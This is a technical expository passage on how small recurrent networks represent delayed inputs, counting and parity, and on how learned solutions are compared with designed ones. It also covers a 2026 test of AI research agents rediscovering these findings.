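For the linear network, Sharma and colleagues derive the expected squared error exactly. Once the first $k$ steps are over, the expected error at each step is

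$$\underbrace{p\nu(a_k-1)^2}_{\text{task}} + \underbrace{p\nu\sum_{s\neq k}a_s^2}_{\text{projection interference}} - \underbrace{2p^2\mu^2\sum_{s\neq k}a_s}_{\text{mean correction}} + \underbrace{p^2\mu^2\sum_{s\neq s'}a_sa_{s'}}_{\text{composition interference}}.$$

During the first $k$ steps, only the two interference terms apply. Here $\mu$ is the mean of the nonzero inputs. The paper's main text calls $\nu$ their variance, but its appendix defines $\nu$ as the mean of their squares, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also uses that definition.

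The appendix is right, and a network that always outputs zero is enough to settle it. All its projections are zero, so the formula gives an error of $p\nu$. Its true average squared error is the mean square of the inputs, which is $p/3$ for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. So $\nu$ must be 1/3. The variance is 1/12, which would make the loss four times too small. (If the nonzero inputs averaged zero, the two definitions would agree.)

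The table shows what lowers each term. It also compares the example network with the best linear two-unit network that Sharma and colleagues trained on the 2-delay task with 30% of inputs nonzero. The figures are totals over 20 steps. The example network's readout is shortened from (0, 2) to (0, 0.9).

| Term | What lowers it | Example network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | $a_k$ close to 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
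| Projection interference | other projections close to 0 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Mean correction | other projections positive | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| Composition interference | projections with opposite signs | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Total | | 0.83 | 0.80 |

A network that always outputs zero would score 1.80. With its original readout of (0, 2), the example network would do worse, scoring about 2.45, because it would output the due number in full along with the wrong ones. The shorter readout reduces the wrong numbers but also cuts the due number by more than half. The trained network's task term implies that it, too, outputs only about 45% of the due number.

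Mean correction is the least intuitive term. Sharma rearranges the formula in a way that makes it clearer:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)\Big[(a_k-1)^2+\sum_{s\ne k}a_s^2\Big] + p^2\mu^2\Big(\sum_s a_s-1\Big)^2.$$

The last part is the squared gap between the average output and the average target. A network without an output bias can reduce it with the makeshift bias described earlier, since even useless past inputs help raise the output to the right average. On long sequences, the best actual output bias removes this part and leaves only the task and projection terms, up to a constant factor.

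### From a line to a spiral

Sharma and colleagues followed one linear two-unit network as it learned the 3-delay task from 50,000 sequences of 20 steps, in which 10% of inputs were nonzero. The measured loss fell in stages, and the formula predicted it closely. The eigenvalues of $W_h$ show how the feature directions changed during training.

| Training step | Eigenvalues of $W_h$ | Effect on a stored input |
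|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24, −0.20 | fades almost at once |
| 12,500 | 0.83, 0.13 | fades slowly along one line |
| 14,700 | 0.63, 0.52 | no steady rotation yet |
| 15,000 | 0.59 ± 0.13i | turns about 12° a step |
| 17,500 | 0.68 ± 0.37i | turns about 29° a step |

At first all the feature directions lined up with the readout. At step 12,500 one eigenvalue was so small that anything off the main line vanished within a step or two. The network was in effect outputting a fading average of its recent inputs. That lowers the task term and uses mean correction, but it can't single out the input from three steps ago, and the loss stopped improving for a while.

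Then the two eigenvalues moved together and became a complex pair, and the directions fanned out in order of age. Sharma reports that the newest direction, $w_0$, separated first, and guesses that its movement started the others. The projection of the due input grew, so the task term dropped sharply. Projection interference rose, but the drop in the task term outweighed it. In the end, the directions spiral into the origin, turning about 30 degrees at each step, and $w_3$ projects most strongly onto the readout.

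In each of these snapshots, the origin is the only fixed point, and it is stable. So this drop in the loss happened without any fixed point appearing, disappearing or changing stability, and without a ghost. The only change at the origin was that states began to circle it as they approached, instead of approaching directly.

Sharma and colleagues prove that the loss per step stays finite on ever longer sequences only if both eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, except for weights balanced so exactly that training would never find them. Old inputs must therefore shrink in the hidden state, which explains why the spiral goes inwards. Their evidence for the rotation is experimental. They trained networks at 90,000 combinations of trace and determinant for each of six versions of the task, and the lowest loss always fell in the region where the eigenvalues are complex and the state spirals inwards.

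Sharma asks why four relevant inputs end up in a twelve-spoked spiral rather than a square. The loss formula suggests an answer. In a square, $w_1$ points directly away from $w_3$ and is longer, because it has had less time to shrink, so a linear readout produces a large negative error. If inputs average zero, a spiral that turns 90 degrees a step can remove at most 25% of a silent network's expected error on this task, compared with about 30% for one that turns 30 degrees. Mean correction favours the 30-degree spiral further, since most of its larger projections are positive.

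### The free half-plane

The square becomes a good arrangement once the output passes through a ReLU. The inputs are never negative, so the network loses nothing by being unable to output a negative number. If nonzero inputs are rare enough that at most one is in memory at a time, the expected error is proportional to

$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a_k)-1\big)^2+\sum_{s\neq k}\mathrm{ReLU}(a_s)^2.$$

A wrong age with a negative projection now adds nothing to the loss. On the state-space plot, feature directions in the half-plane opposite the readout cause no interference, and the ideal arrangement puts all of them except $w_k$ there. When Sharma compared this approximation with measured losses, the error was under 5% in most cases with fewer than 10% of inputs nonzero. With 30% nonzero, it was over 10% for all the networks tested.

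One spiral for the 3-delay task turns 90 degrees and halves in length at each step. Its directions are (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0), (0, −0.125) and so on. With the readout (0, −8), the projections are 0, −4, 0, 1, 0, −0.25, 0, 0.0625. After a single input of 4, a linear readout would output −16 at the second step. The ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the network outputs 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0.25. The only visible error is the 0.25, four steps after the correct output.

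But the arrangement can fail when inputs come close together. Suppose the sequence is 4, 0, 4, 0. At the fourth step, the network should output the first 4, which adds 4 to the sum, but the second 4 adds −16, so the output is 0. The output will also be 0 whenever the input two steps after the one that is due is at least a quarter as large. This would happen most of the time if every input were nonzero, but less than 1% of the time if only 1% were.

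Sharma and colleagues speculate that this kind of silencing is why trained networks use the free half-plane only when inputs are sparse. The table gives the total angle from $w_0$ to $w_k$ in the best of 100 networks with linear memory and a ReLU readout.

| Delay | No zeros | 70% zeros | 90% zeros | 97% zeros | 99% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79° | 274° | 268° | 180° | 273° |
| 3 | 82° | 269° | 270° | 270° | 270° |
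| 5 | 86° | 797° | 257° | 230° | 232° |
| 7 | 94° | 107° | 265° | 256° | 248° |

The paper describes this as a shift from about 90 to about 270 degrees. That is very accurate at a delay of 3, where the sparse solution is the square, which turns the stored input 90 degrees at each step and shrinks it to between 43% and 47% of its length. At other delays, 270 is a rougher approximation. The switch also happens at a higher percentage of zeros when the delay is longer. It had happened by 70% zeros for delays of 2 and 3, but happened between 70% and 90% for a delay of 7.

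A finer sweep at a delay of 7, with 1,000 networks at each of 200 levels of sparsity, found an unstable band between the two regimes. The 797 degrees in the table, more than two full turns, looks like an example of this instability. Sharma notes that the best networks at almost any one level agreed closely, so a few odd runs can't explain the band. The thesis suggests that a third strategy works best only in this range, but nobody has worked out what it is. The theory therefore doesn't yet predict which picture training will produce for inputs of intermediate sparsity.

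### Forgetting in one step

Besides forgetting only gradually once it holds more inputs than it has units, linear memory has to space its directions evenly around an ellipse as they shrink. From a delay of 4 upwards, such a spiral can't put all the unwanted directions in the free half-plane without making some of them negligibly short. A ReLU in the recurrence removes both limits:

$$h_t = W_h\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}) + w_x x_t.$$

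If both entries of the state are negative, the ReLU sets both to zero and the next step starts afresh. The following network uses this to solve the 2-delay task perfectly for isolated inputs:

$$W_h=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad w_x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad w_y=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Steps since a 4 arrived | State | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
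| 0 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| 2 | (−4, −4) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

While the 4 is waiting, it stays on the positive axes, which lie in the free half-plane and which the ReLU doesn't change. When it is due, it moves to the negative quadrant, where the readout outputs it, and the next ReLU erases it. But if 4 and 2 are consecutive inputs, the network outputs 0, 0, 3, 0 instead of 0, 0, 4, 2. The 2 reduces the output for the 4 and is then erased along with it. The network works perfectly only if nonzero numbers arrive at least three steps apart, so that it outputs each one before the next arrives.

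The best trained networks with a ReLU in both places look much like this when 99% of inputs are zero. At each delay Sharma and colleagues tried, the waiting inputs lay in the free half-plane and only the due one lay outside it. The waiting directions were often in the positive quadrant, where the ReLU changes nothing. At short delays, many networks stored inputs of the $k+1$ relevant ages and nothing older. At longer delays, two units weren't flexible enough to hold several inputs in the positive quadrant and then move only the due one to the negative side, so older inputs remained in the hidden state.

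### How often training gets there

Each of these pictures shows the best of many networks, usually 100. Choosing the best is a sensible way to find out what a good solution looks like, but we learn little from it about a typical run. To study typical runs, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each type at four delays and three levels of sparsity, and counted how many met a rough test for the expected arrangement.

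| Type of network | Share that passed, across the 12 settings |
|---|---|
| Linear | 11% to 31% |
| Linear memory, ReLU readout | 21% to 54% |
| ReLU memory and readout | 8% to 31% |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* summarises this as roughly 8% to 54%. Training a single network with ReLU memory would more likely than not produce a different picture. Sharma and colleagues attribute much of this to optimisation, which is very hard for gradient descent with only two hidden units.

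The percentages are also less reliable than they look. For networks with a ReLU readout, the test requires the total angle to be above 180 degrees and the larger eigenvalue to have a size between 0.5 and 1. In seven of the 12 settings, the best network that the paper plots has an eigenvalue size of 0.35 to 0.48, so it would fail this test. The test for ReLU memory, as printed, limits the due input's projection to less than 0.1, which is presumably a misprint. The range is therefore better read as a sign that the predicted arrangements are common but far from guaranteed than as a success rate.

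### More inputs, more units

When each step has several inputs, training determines which ones a network remembers as well as for how long. In the five-input experiment described earlier, the best two-unit networks kept five inputs, then three, two and one as the delay grew. They dropped some inputs completely even though the least important counted for about 89% as much in the loss as the most important. Holding an input for only part of the delay uses up space in the hidden state without ever producing a right answer, so it would be better to remember a few inputs for the whole delay than all of them for part of it.

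With no delay, the five directions form a regular pentagon. It is regular partly because Sharma and colleagues, to make the plots easier to read, forced the readout for each input to equal its feature direction at the due age. When they trained the readout separately, the pentagon became irregular. For a single delayed input, this constraint made little difference.

Larger networks also have a free region. On a 2-delay task with ten inputs, a network has to keep track of 30 combinations of input and age. The best network with two units handled two of the inputs and ignored the rest. With five units it handled many more, with some interference, and with ten units it handled all ten inputs with almost no interference. Nearly all of the unwanted projections in the ten-unit network were negative, so the ReLU removed them.

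The largest test used 1,000 networks with 100 units, a delay of 2 and 75 inputs, or 225 combinations. In every network the unwanted projections were negative on average, and the networks with the lowest loss had positive projections for the inputs that were due. Some networks had negative projections for those inputs too, so they failed at the task. Training with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through for negative values, removed this failure, so it was probably a training problem and not a limit of the design. An average is weaker evidence than a complete plot, because it can be negative while many individual projections are positive. The averages support the claim that networks with 100 units use the free region, but not that they share the finer geometry seen with two.

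Changing the task has a bigger effect than adding units. Sharma and colleagues also tried a random delay of up to ten steps, with a cue that signaled when to start the output. Many of the best two-unit networks then placed the ages of an input along a shrinking line instead of a spiral, and some kept two or three inputs apart in different directions. The researchers call these results preliminary, and two units can't do this version perfectly. Still, the spiral seems to be specific to tasks with a fixed delay.

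### Setting AI agents the same problem

In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used the same findings to test AI research agents. The test took place in Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They received the $k$-delay task, the means to train networks on it, and the question of how RNNs represent time and divide their memory. They had no web access, and Du and Chung withheld the paper that reported the findings. A separate GPT-5.5 agent then checked the final reports against ten findings from that paper.

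| Group of findings | Recovered, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Linear networks: directions that depend on age, smooth forgetting | 60.5% |
| Nonlinear networks: abrupt forgetting and its mechanism | 7.4% |
| Trade-offs between number of inputs and length of memory | 53.7% |
| All ten | 41.9% |

Two other agent systems did much worse with at least as much experiment time. One recovered 6.7%, and the other recovered between 0% and 11.1%, depending on the model it ran on. But Station did worse on this paper than on the other two in the study, where it recovered 75.8% and 70.4% of the findings. For those two, the agents had already-trained models to examine from the start.

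Du and Chung found that the agents often worked on improving memory performance, which has a clear score, and paid less attention to how the networks stored and erased inputs. Abrupt forgetting is hard to discover by improving performance, because a better loss doesn't reveal it. It becomes visible when someone follows a single input through the hidden state.

The 7.4% may be slightly unfair to the agents. One of the three nonlinear findings on the checklist concerns a change of geometry in "nonlinear recurrent models" as inputs become sparser, but Sharma and colleagues measured the shift in angle in networks with linear memory and a ReLU readout. Some of the agents may also have been helped by having the ideas in their training data, since Sharma's thesis dates from June 2025 and the models' knowledge cutoffs run as late as January 2026. Du and Chung can't rule this out, though they report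 that the models didn't produce most of the study's findings when asked directly.

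## When a learned solution matches a designed one

Researchers often report that a trained network has learned a known algorithm, or that its hidden states form the picture a theory predicts. Such a claim can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Here are five kinds of match between a network and a design (or a second network), from weakest to strongest.

| Match | What agrees | Test |
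|---|---|---|
| Test match | Outputs on data like the training data | Run both on fresh samples |
| Extended match | Outputs on longer or unusual sequences | Run both on sequences chosen to be difficult |
| State match | The sets of hidden states, after relabelling or a linear map | Fit the map on some sequences and check it on others |
| Transition match | Where each input sends each state | Put both in corresponding states, apply each input and compare |
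| Weight match | The weights, up to rescaling and reordering of units | Bring both into a standard form and compare |

### Why a weaker match doesn't guarantee a stronger one

In the parity task, the input is a row of zeros and ones, and the output should be 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. A designed solution needs only two states, one for "even" and one for "odd". It is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and input, and an output for each state.

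A machine that counts ones up to 10 and then stops counting gives the right parity for every sequence of up to ten items but the wrong one after eleven ones. It therefore has a test match with the parity machine on short sequences but no extended match. If two finite-state machines with $m$ and $n$ states agree on every sequence of up to $m+n-2$ items, they agree on all sequences, so testing can stop at that length. Here $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 11, which gives 11, the length at which the faulty machine first fails. No such guarantee covers a network whose hidden state can take infinitely many values.

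Two machines can both compute parity without error but have four states each, placed at the corners of a square. Both output the first coordinate.

- Machine A counts ones modulo 4. Each 1 moves it along the cycle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and back to (0, 0), and a 0 leaves it in place.
- Machine B stores two parities. A 1 flips the first coordinate and a 0 flips the second.

Machines A and B each have an extended match with the two-state design, but neither has a state match with it, because four states can't pair off with two. A and B have a state match with each other, since their plots show the same four points with the same outputs. They don't have a transition match, because after two ones A is at (0, 1) and B is back at (0, 0).

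This gap exists because the state match compares only sets of points. If the states corresponded after every possible sequence, the transitions between them would have to correspond too. Only the states that no sequence reaches would remain untested, and a researcher would have to put the network into those states to test them.

For the last gap, one ReLU unit is enough. Start it at 1, feed it zeros and ones, and update it by either of these rules:

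$$h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + x - 1), \qquad h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h + x - 2).$$

Both units stay at 1 until the first 0 arrives and then stay at 0, so they go through the same states on every sequence of 0s and 1s. But the weight from the unit to itself is 1 in the first rule and 2 in the second, and rescaling can't change that weight. From a state of 0.5, which neither unit ever reaches, an input of 1 leads to 0.5 under the first rule and to 0 under the second.

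Trained networks rarely match a design exactly, so a test needs a tolerance. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, give a set of conditions for this, written for the layers of a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The same conditions work for the steps of a recurrent network. Let $\alpha$ translate hidden states into the design's states, let $D$ be the design's update rule, and let $s_t$ be the state the design reaches by itself. Two of the conditions become

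$$\Pr\big[\alpha(F(h_t,x_t)) = D(\alpha(h_t),x_t)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon, \qquad \Pr\big[\alpha(h_t)=s_t\big] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The first condition covers one step at a time, and the second covers the whole run up to step $t$. A network can pass the first and fail the second because errors can build up. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, about 37% of runs are still right after 100 steps. Under two further conditions, the researcher must be able to replace a piece of the network with the corresponding piece of the design, translated back into hidden states, without changing the output. Palumbo and colleagues note that the best-known analysis of modular addition offered evidence about single components but not about the accumulated error.

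### Designing a counter

The oldest well-studied comparison between a learned and a designed solution in a network with two hidden units concerns counting. The network reads strings of the form $a^nb^n$, meaning some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *aaabbb*, and has to predict the next symbol. It can't predict when the first *b* will come, but after that every symbol is determined, up to and including the *a* that starts the next string. No finite-state machine can handle all of these strings, because it would need a separate state for every $n$.

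A single real number can do it. Let $d$ start at 1, multiply it by −1/2 at every *a* and by −2 at every *b*, and predict the start of a new string when $d$ is above 0.6. For *aaabbb*:

| Symbol | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1 |

After equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, $d$ is back at exactly 1. The minus signs widen the range of thresholds that can detect this. One step before the end, $d$ is −1/2, well below the threshold, and two steps before the end, it is 1/4, so any threshold between 1/4 and 1 will work. If the counter multiplied by 1/2 and 2 instead, $d$ would be 1/2 one step before the end, and the threshold would have to lie between 1/2 and 1.

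In *Designing a Counter*, Hölldobler, Kalinke and Lehmann (1997) designed networks for this task by hand. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe these designs as oscillating, with a linear update of the state, and report that they can predict strings of any length if the arithmetic is precise enough. After 50 *a*'s, the $d$ in the table has shrunk to about $10^{-15}$. If the fixed point is at 0.5, for example, a hidden state that close to it is barely distinguishable from it on a computer that stores 16 digits.

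### What training finds

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks on 356 strings with $n$ from 1 to 11. Each network had two logistic hidden units, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose value rose steadily with each *a*. While the network reads *a*'s, the first unit swings around a fixed point in ever smaller steps. The first *b* shuts that unit off and turns on the second, which swings outwards in growing steps until it crosses the decision line. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

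The input can switch the units on and off in this way because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. When an input shifts a unit's sum from the steep part to a flat part, the unit becomes almost insensitive to the old state. A simple RNN can only add its inputs, but this effect lets it approximate the design's two different multipliers.

The hidden state while the *a*'s are arriving determines everything the network does once the *b*'s begin, so it must contain the exact count. Wiles and Elman also wrote that nobody could read the count from the state at that point, which can't be literally true, though the count is not in the form they were looking for.

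*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a report from the University of California, San Diego, gives the largest eigenvalue at the relevant fixed point for each input in four two-unit networks. These values can be compared with the two eigenvalues in the design above, −1/2 and −2, whose product is 1.

| Type of solution | Eigenvalue under *a* | Eigenvalue under *b* | Product | Longest $n$ handled |
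|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Steady | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Oscillating | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 | 16 |
| Oscillating | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | 25 |

The two oscillating networks come within about 3% of the design's condition. The steady ones, which move in one direction under *a* and another under *b*, are far from it. The report adds a second condition, that the fixed point for *a* must lie on the line along which the network's saddle under *b* attracts. When this condition is met, only the small offset that holds the count carries over from the *a*'s to the *b*'s.

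The eigenvalues also explain why the learned counters fail at some length. Let $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ be the two multipliers. After $n$ of each symbol, the offset is $(\lambda_a\lambda_b)^n$ times its starting value instead of exactly 1 times. Two steps earlier, when the offset was last on the same side, it was smaller by a factor of $\lambda_b^2$. In a purely linear model, a fixed threshold can separate those two moments for all lengths up to $N$ only if

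$$N - 1 < \frac{2\ln|\lambda_b|}{|\ln(\lambda_a\lambda_b)|}.$$

The formula gives limits of 24 and 40 for the two oscillating networks. The actual limits were 16 and 25, so the formula ranks the networks correctly but overestimates their limits by 50% and 60%, presumably because the logistic curve distorts the steps. Two networks are too few to test the formula, so this comparison only suggests that it is plausible. The formula for a steady counter lacks the factor of 2, so the same mismatch would allow only about half the length.

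Knowing the mechanism also helps predict how a network will behave on unusual strings. The order of the multiplications doesn't matter in the design, so the design should also handle strings in which *a*'s and *b*'s are mixed. The network that reached 16 correctly predicted the end of *aabaabbb*, although it had seen no mixed strings in training.

The solution extends to strings with three equal blocks, of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s. Wiles and colleagues describe a network with two hidden units in which the inputs change the weights. While it reads the *b*'s, the network counts down along one direction and up again along another. The eigenvalues pair off as before: −0.725 for *a* with −1.42 for *b*, and −0.762 for *b* with −1.34 for *c*. Both products are within 3% of 1. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* credits Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman's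 1999 paper with showing that such a network learns by counting up and down.

The learned counters match each other more closely than they match the design. In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues sorted the weights of about 200 successful two-unit networks by similarity and found eight main groups. A single solution would be expected to produce eight groups, because it has $2\times2\times2$ equivalent versions. The two units can be swapped, and each logistic unit can be replaced by its mirror image, $1-h$, with the weights adjusted to compensate. After converting every network to a standard form, Bodén and colleagues concluded that all the successful ones had essentially the same solution.

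Counters can also work without oscillating. Bodén and colleagues cite Hölldobler's work for such counters, but had never seen training produce one that generalised well. A designed solution may therefore be correct and fit in the same network, yet still be a poor guide to what training will find.

### Why training stops short of the perfect counter

Training does not reliably produce even the oscillating solution. In Wiles and Elman's experiment, one network handled strings up to $n=18$ after two million inputs, but after three million, no network handled strings beyond $n=11$. Bodén and colleagues defined success as handling every string up to $n=12$, and found success rates of 60% with the best settings and around 20% on average.

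They trace this to the same eigenvalues. To fit many swings into the space between 0 and 1, a unit's swings have to shrink or grow slowly, which puts its eigenvalue close to −1. A bifurcation occurs at −1, where the fixed point switches between attracting and repelling. The first unit has to stay just on the attracting side and the second just on the repelling side. Near this border the slope of the loss is steep and erratic, so a single training step can move the weights far from the solution.

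Changing the search method helps a lot. Wiles and colleagues describe a procedure that makes random changes to the weights and keeps only those that improve prediction. It learned the task stably, and one network reached $n=49$. Wiles and Elman reached $n=85$ by adjusting the recurrent weights of a trained network by hand. Two logistic units can therefore count much further than they learned to with gradient descent.

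The training objective, as well as the search, can keep a network from learning the designed solution. In 2024 Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir built a long short-term memory network by hand that handles $a^nb^n$ perfectly, and showed that it is not at a minimum of the usual training loss, even with the usual penalties on large weights. It is at a minimum of an objective that adds the length of the network's shortest description to the length of the data's description.

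Wiles and Elman's training set shows how a worse counter can score better on the usual loss. Seven of its strings have eleven *a*'s and none has more, so the eleventh *a* is always followed by a *b*. A network that gives this *b* a probability near 1 has a lower training loss than one that leaves some probability for a twelfth *a*, although the second network is closer to the rule.

A single ReLU unit can count exactly by adding 1 for every *a*, subtracting 1 for every *b*, and keeping the total. In *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues give three conditions on the unit's weights that identify an exact counter. Checking these conditions covers strings of every length, which testing cannot do. The conditions must hold exactly, because small errors compound over time. If the unit's weight on its own previous value is 0.99 instead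 of 1, a stored 1 shrinks to 0.37 over 100 steps.

### Parity and merging states

Parity needs only two states, however long the sequence, so small errors in the hidden state needn't accumulate as they do in a counter. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on every sequence of up to ten items. The network then answered correctly on sequences of up to 10,000 items.

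To see what the network had learned, the researchers turned it into a finite-state machine after each round of training, treating sequences that led to the same hidden state as one state of the machine. Early in training, the machine had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence, which amounts to memorising the data. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the machine was finite and the error fell for sequences of all lengths at once.

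Nothing in the loss asks for long sequences to work, so the merging needs an explanation. Suppose two sequences should always give the same outputs, and the network is already right about one of them. Moving the second hidden state towards the first then improves the second prediction, because nearby states give similar outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe modelled such a pair, treating the hidden states and the map to the outputs as freely adjustable, and solved for the squared distance at the end of training:

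$$\lVert dh\rVert^2 = \tfrac12 A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac14 A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2}.$$

$A_{\text{low}}$ measures how much the correct outputs of the two sequences differ over all the continuations in the training data. $A_{\text{high}}$ is the initial squared distance between the two states, minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how much the initial outputs differ relative to that distance.

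If $A_{\text{low}}$ is 0 and $A_{\text{high}}$ is −4, the squared distance is $-2+2=0$ and the states merge. If $A_{\text{high}}$ is +4 instead, the squared distance is 4 and they stay apart. If the correct outputs differ, for example with $A_{\text{low}}=3$ and $A_{\text{high}}=-8$, the squared distance is $-4+5=1$. States that have to stay distinct therefore never merge fully. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment agreed on all future outputs.

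The theory also gives a rough condition for the states reached by two sequences to merge, $C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$, where $N$ is the number of continuations, $m$ the length of the shorter sequence, $n$ the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ an unknown constant. $G$ is below 1 when the initial weights are small. With $G=0.5$ and $n=0$, the right-hand side is $8N$ for sequences of length 3 and $256N$ for length 8, so states reached by long sequences merge first. With too little data or large initial weights, no states merge and the network only memorises. In the experiments, the border between the two outcomes was sharp.

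The final machine had far more than two states because states reached by short sequences often don't merge. It became the two-state design only after van Rossem and Saxe applied Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for combining redundant states of a machine. The network therefore has an extended match with the design rather than a one-to-one state match. Its transitions agree with the design's if several learned states may stand for one designed state. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that different animals might likewise learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm.

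The results were similar with tanh in place of ReLU and on tasks defined by random finite-state machines. A small transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging in its hidden layer, though its attention patterns did merge.

Smaller networks can come closer to the design. Llarena (2024), in *Automata in Space*, writes the two-state machine with vectors. The state is (0, 1) for even and (1, 0) for odd. An input of 0 multiplies it by the first of these matrices, and an input of 1 by the second:

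$$A_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A 1 swaps the two coordinates and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Llarena then compared this machine with the hidden states of networks he had trained or built, including recurrent networks with at most three hidden units. As the recurrent networks read a sequence, their hidden states moved between points or regions of the space in the same way that the machine moved between its states. This is a transition match on the states the networks visited.

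### Turning hidden states into code

Van Rossem and Saxe knew which machine to look for. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe MIPS, a method intended to recover the algorithm without prior knowledge of it and write it out as a Python program.

MIPS begins by searching for the smallest recurrent network that gets every test example right, with five seeds at each size. It then simplifies the weights. If the update is linear, any invertible matrix $A$ gives an equivalent network:

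$$h' = Ah,\quad W' = AWA^{-1},\quad V' = AV,\quad U' = UA^{-1},$$

where $W$, $V$ and $U$ are the recurrent, input and readout weights. The plane of hidden states can be stretched, sheared or rotated without changing any output. (With a ReLU in the update, most of these changes would alter the network's behaviour, which is why a weight match for ReLU networks allows only rescaling and reordering.) MIPS uses this freedom to find a version in which the hidden units interact as little as possible, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

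Next, MIPS looks for discrete structure in the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states form four tight clusters, enough to encode two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways to assign the four clusters to the four pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In a network that sums the last two inputs, the states form a slanted grid in the plane, and each point stands for a pair of whole numbers. Such numbers can be recovered from the spacing between points. In one dimension, for example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so they equal $1.5k+0.2$ for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5.

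Once each hidden state has a label, the update rule is a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the simplest formula that reproduces it. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given the same examples in early 2024, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison is too old to apply to current language models. MIPS's failures are more informative here because Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks on which a network reached 100% accuracy. In the 30 tasks where MIPS failed, the network had learned to give the right answers, but MIPS couldn't express the network's solution as code.

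### A triangle of beliefs

For some tasks, theory predicts an arrangement of hidden states instead of a machine or a set of weights, as in Sharma and colleagues' work on delayed inputs. The best-known example concerns prediction.

Suppose a source is a hidden Markov model, like those that Torre and colleagues' networks imitated, with three states. (Call them modes, to keep them apart from a network's hidden states.) At each step it emits a letter. In mode A it emits "A" with probability 0.8 and "B" or "C" with probability 0.1 each, and the other modes work the same way with their own letters. It then stays in its mode with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. An ideal predictor that knows these rules keeps a belief $b$, a list of three probabilities, one for each mode. After seeing letter $x$ it updates them by

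$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,P(x\mid i)\,P(i\to j)}{\sum_i b_i\,P(x\mid i)}.$$

The belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an "A" it is (0.66, 0.17, 0.17), and after a "B" following that it is about (0.31, 0.53, 0.15). Reversing the two letters swaps the first two numbers. The three probabilities add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and every belief is a point in a flat triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each letter maps the triangle into a smaller region inside it. Repeating this for all possible sequences can produce a fractal pattern of points.

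The triangle gives researchers a planar picture to look for in a network of any size. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of sources like this one. They then fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the ideal beliefs,

$$\hat b = Wh + c,$$

choosing $W$ and $c$ to make the squared error as small as possible. For a source with three modes, the projected activity reproduced the fractal in the triangle. For some sources, they had to combine activity from several layers to find the beliefs.

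*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews the work that followed. In 2025 Piotrowski and colleagues proposed and tested a mechanism by which a transformer's attention could do the updating, and Riechers and colleagues extended the analysis to recurrent networks and a wider class of sources.

In the example above, the belief triangle is hard to distinguish from the next-letter probabilities, which are simpler. The probability that the next letter is "A" is $0.1+0.7b_A$, and likewise for the other letters, so these probabilities form a smaller copy of the same triangle. A network trained to predict the next letter has to compute them anyway. To show that a network tracks beliefs about the source, a researcher needs cases in which two beliefs give the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions further ahead. Shai and colleagues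 also used a source with such cases, and found that the network's activity held information about the whole future.

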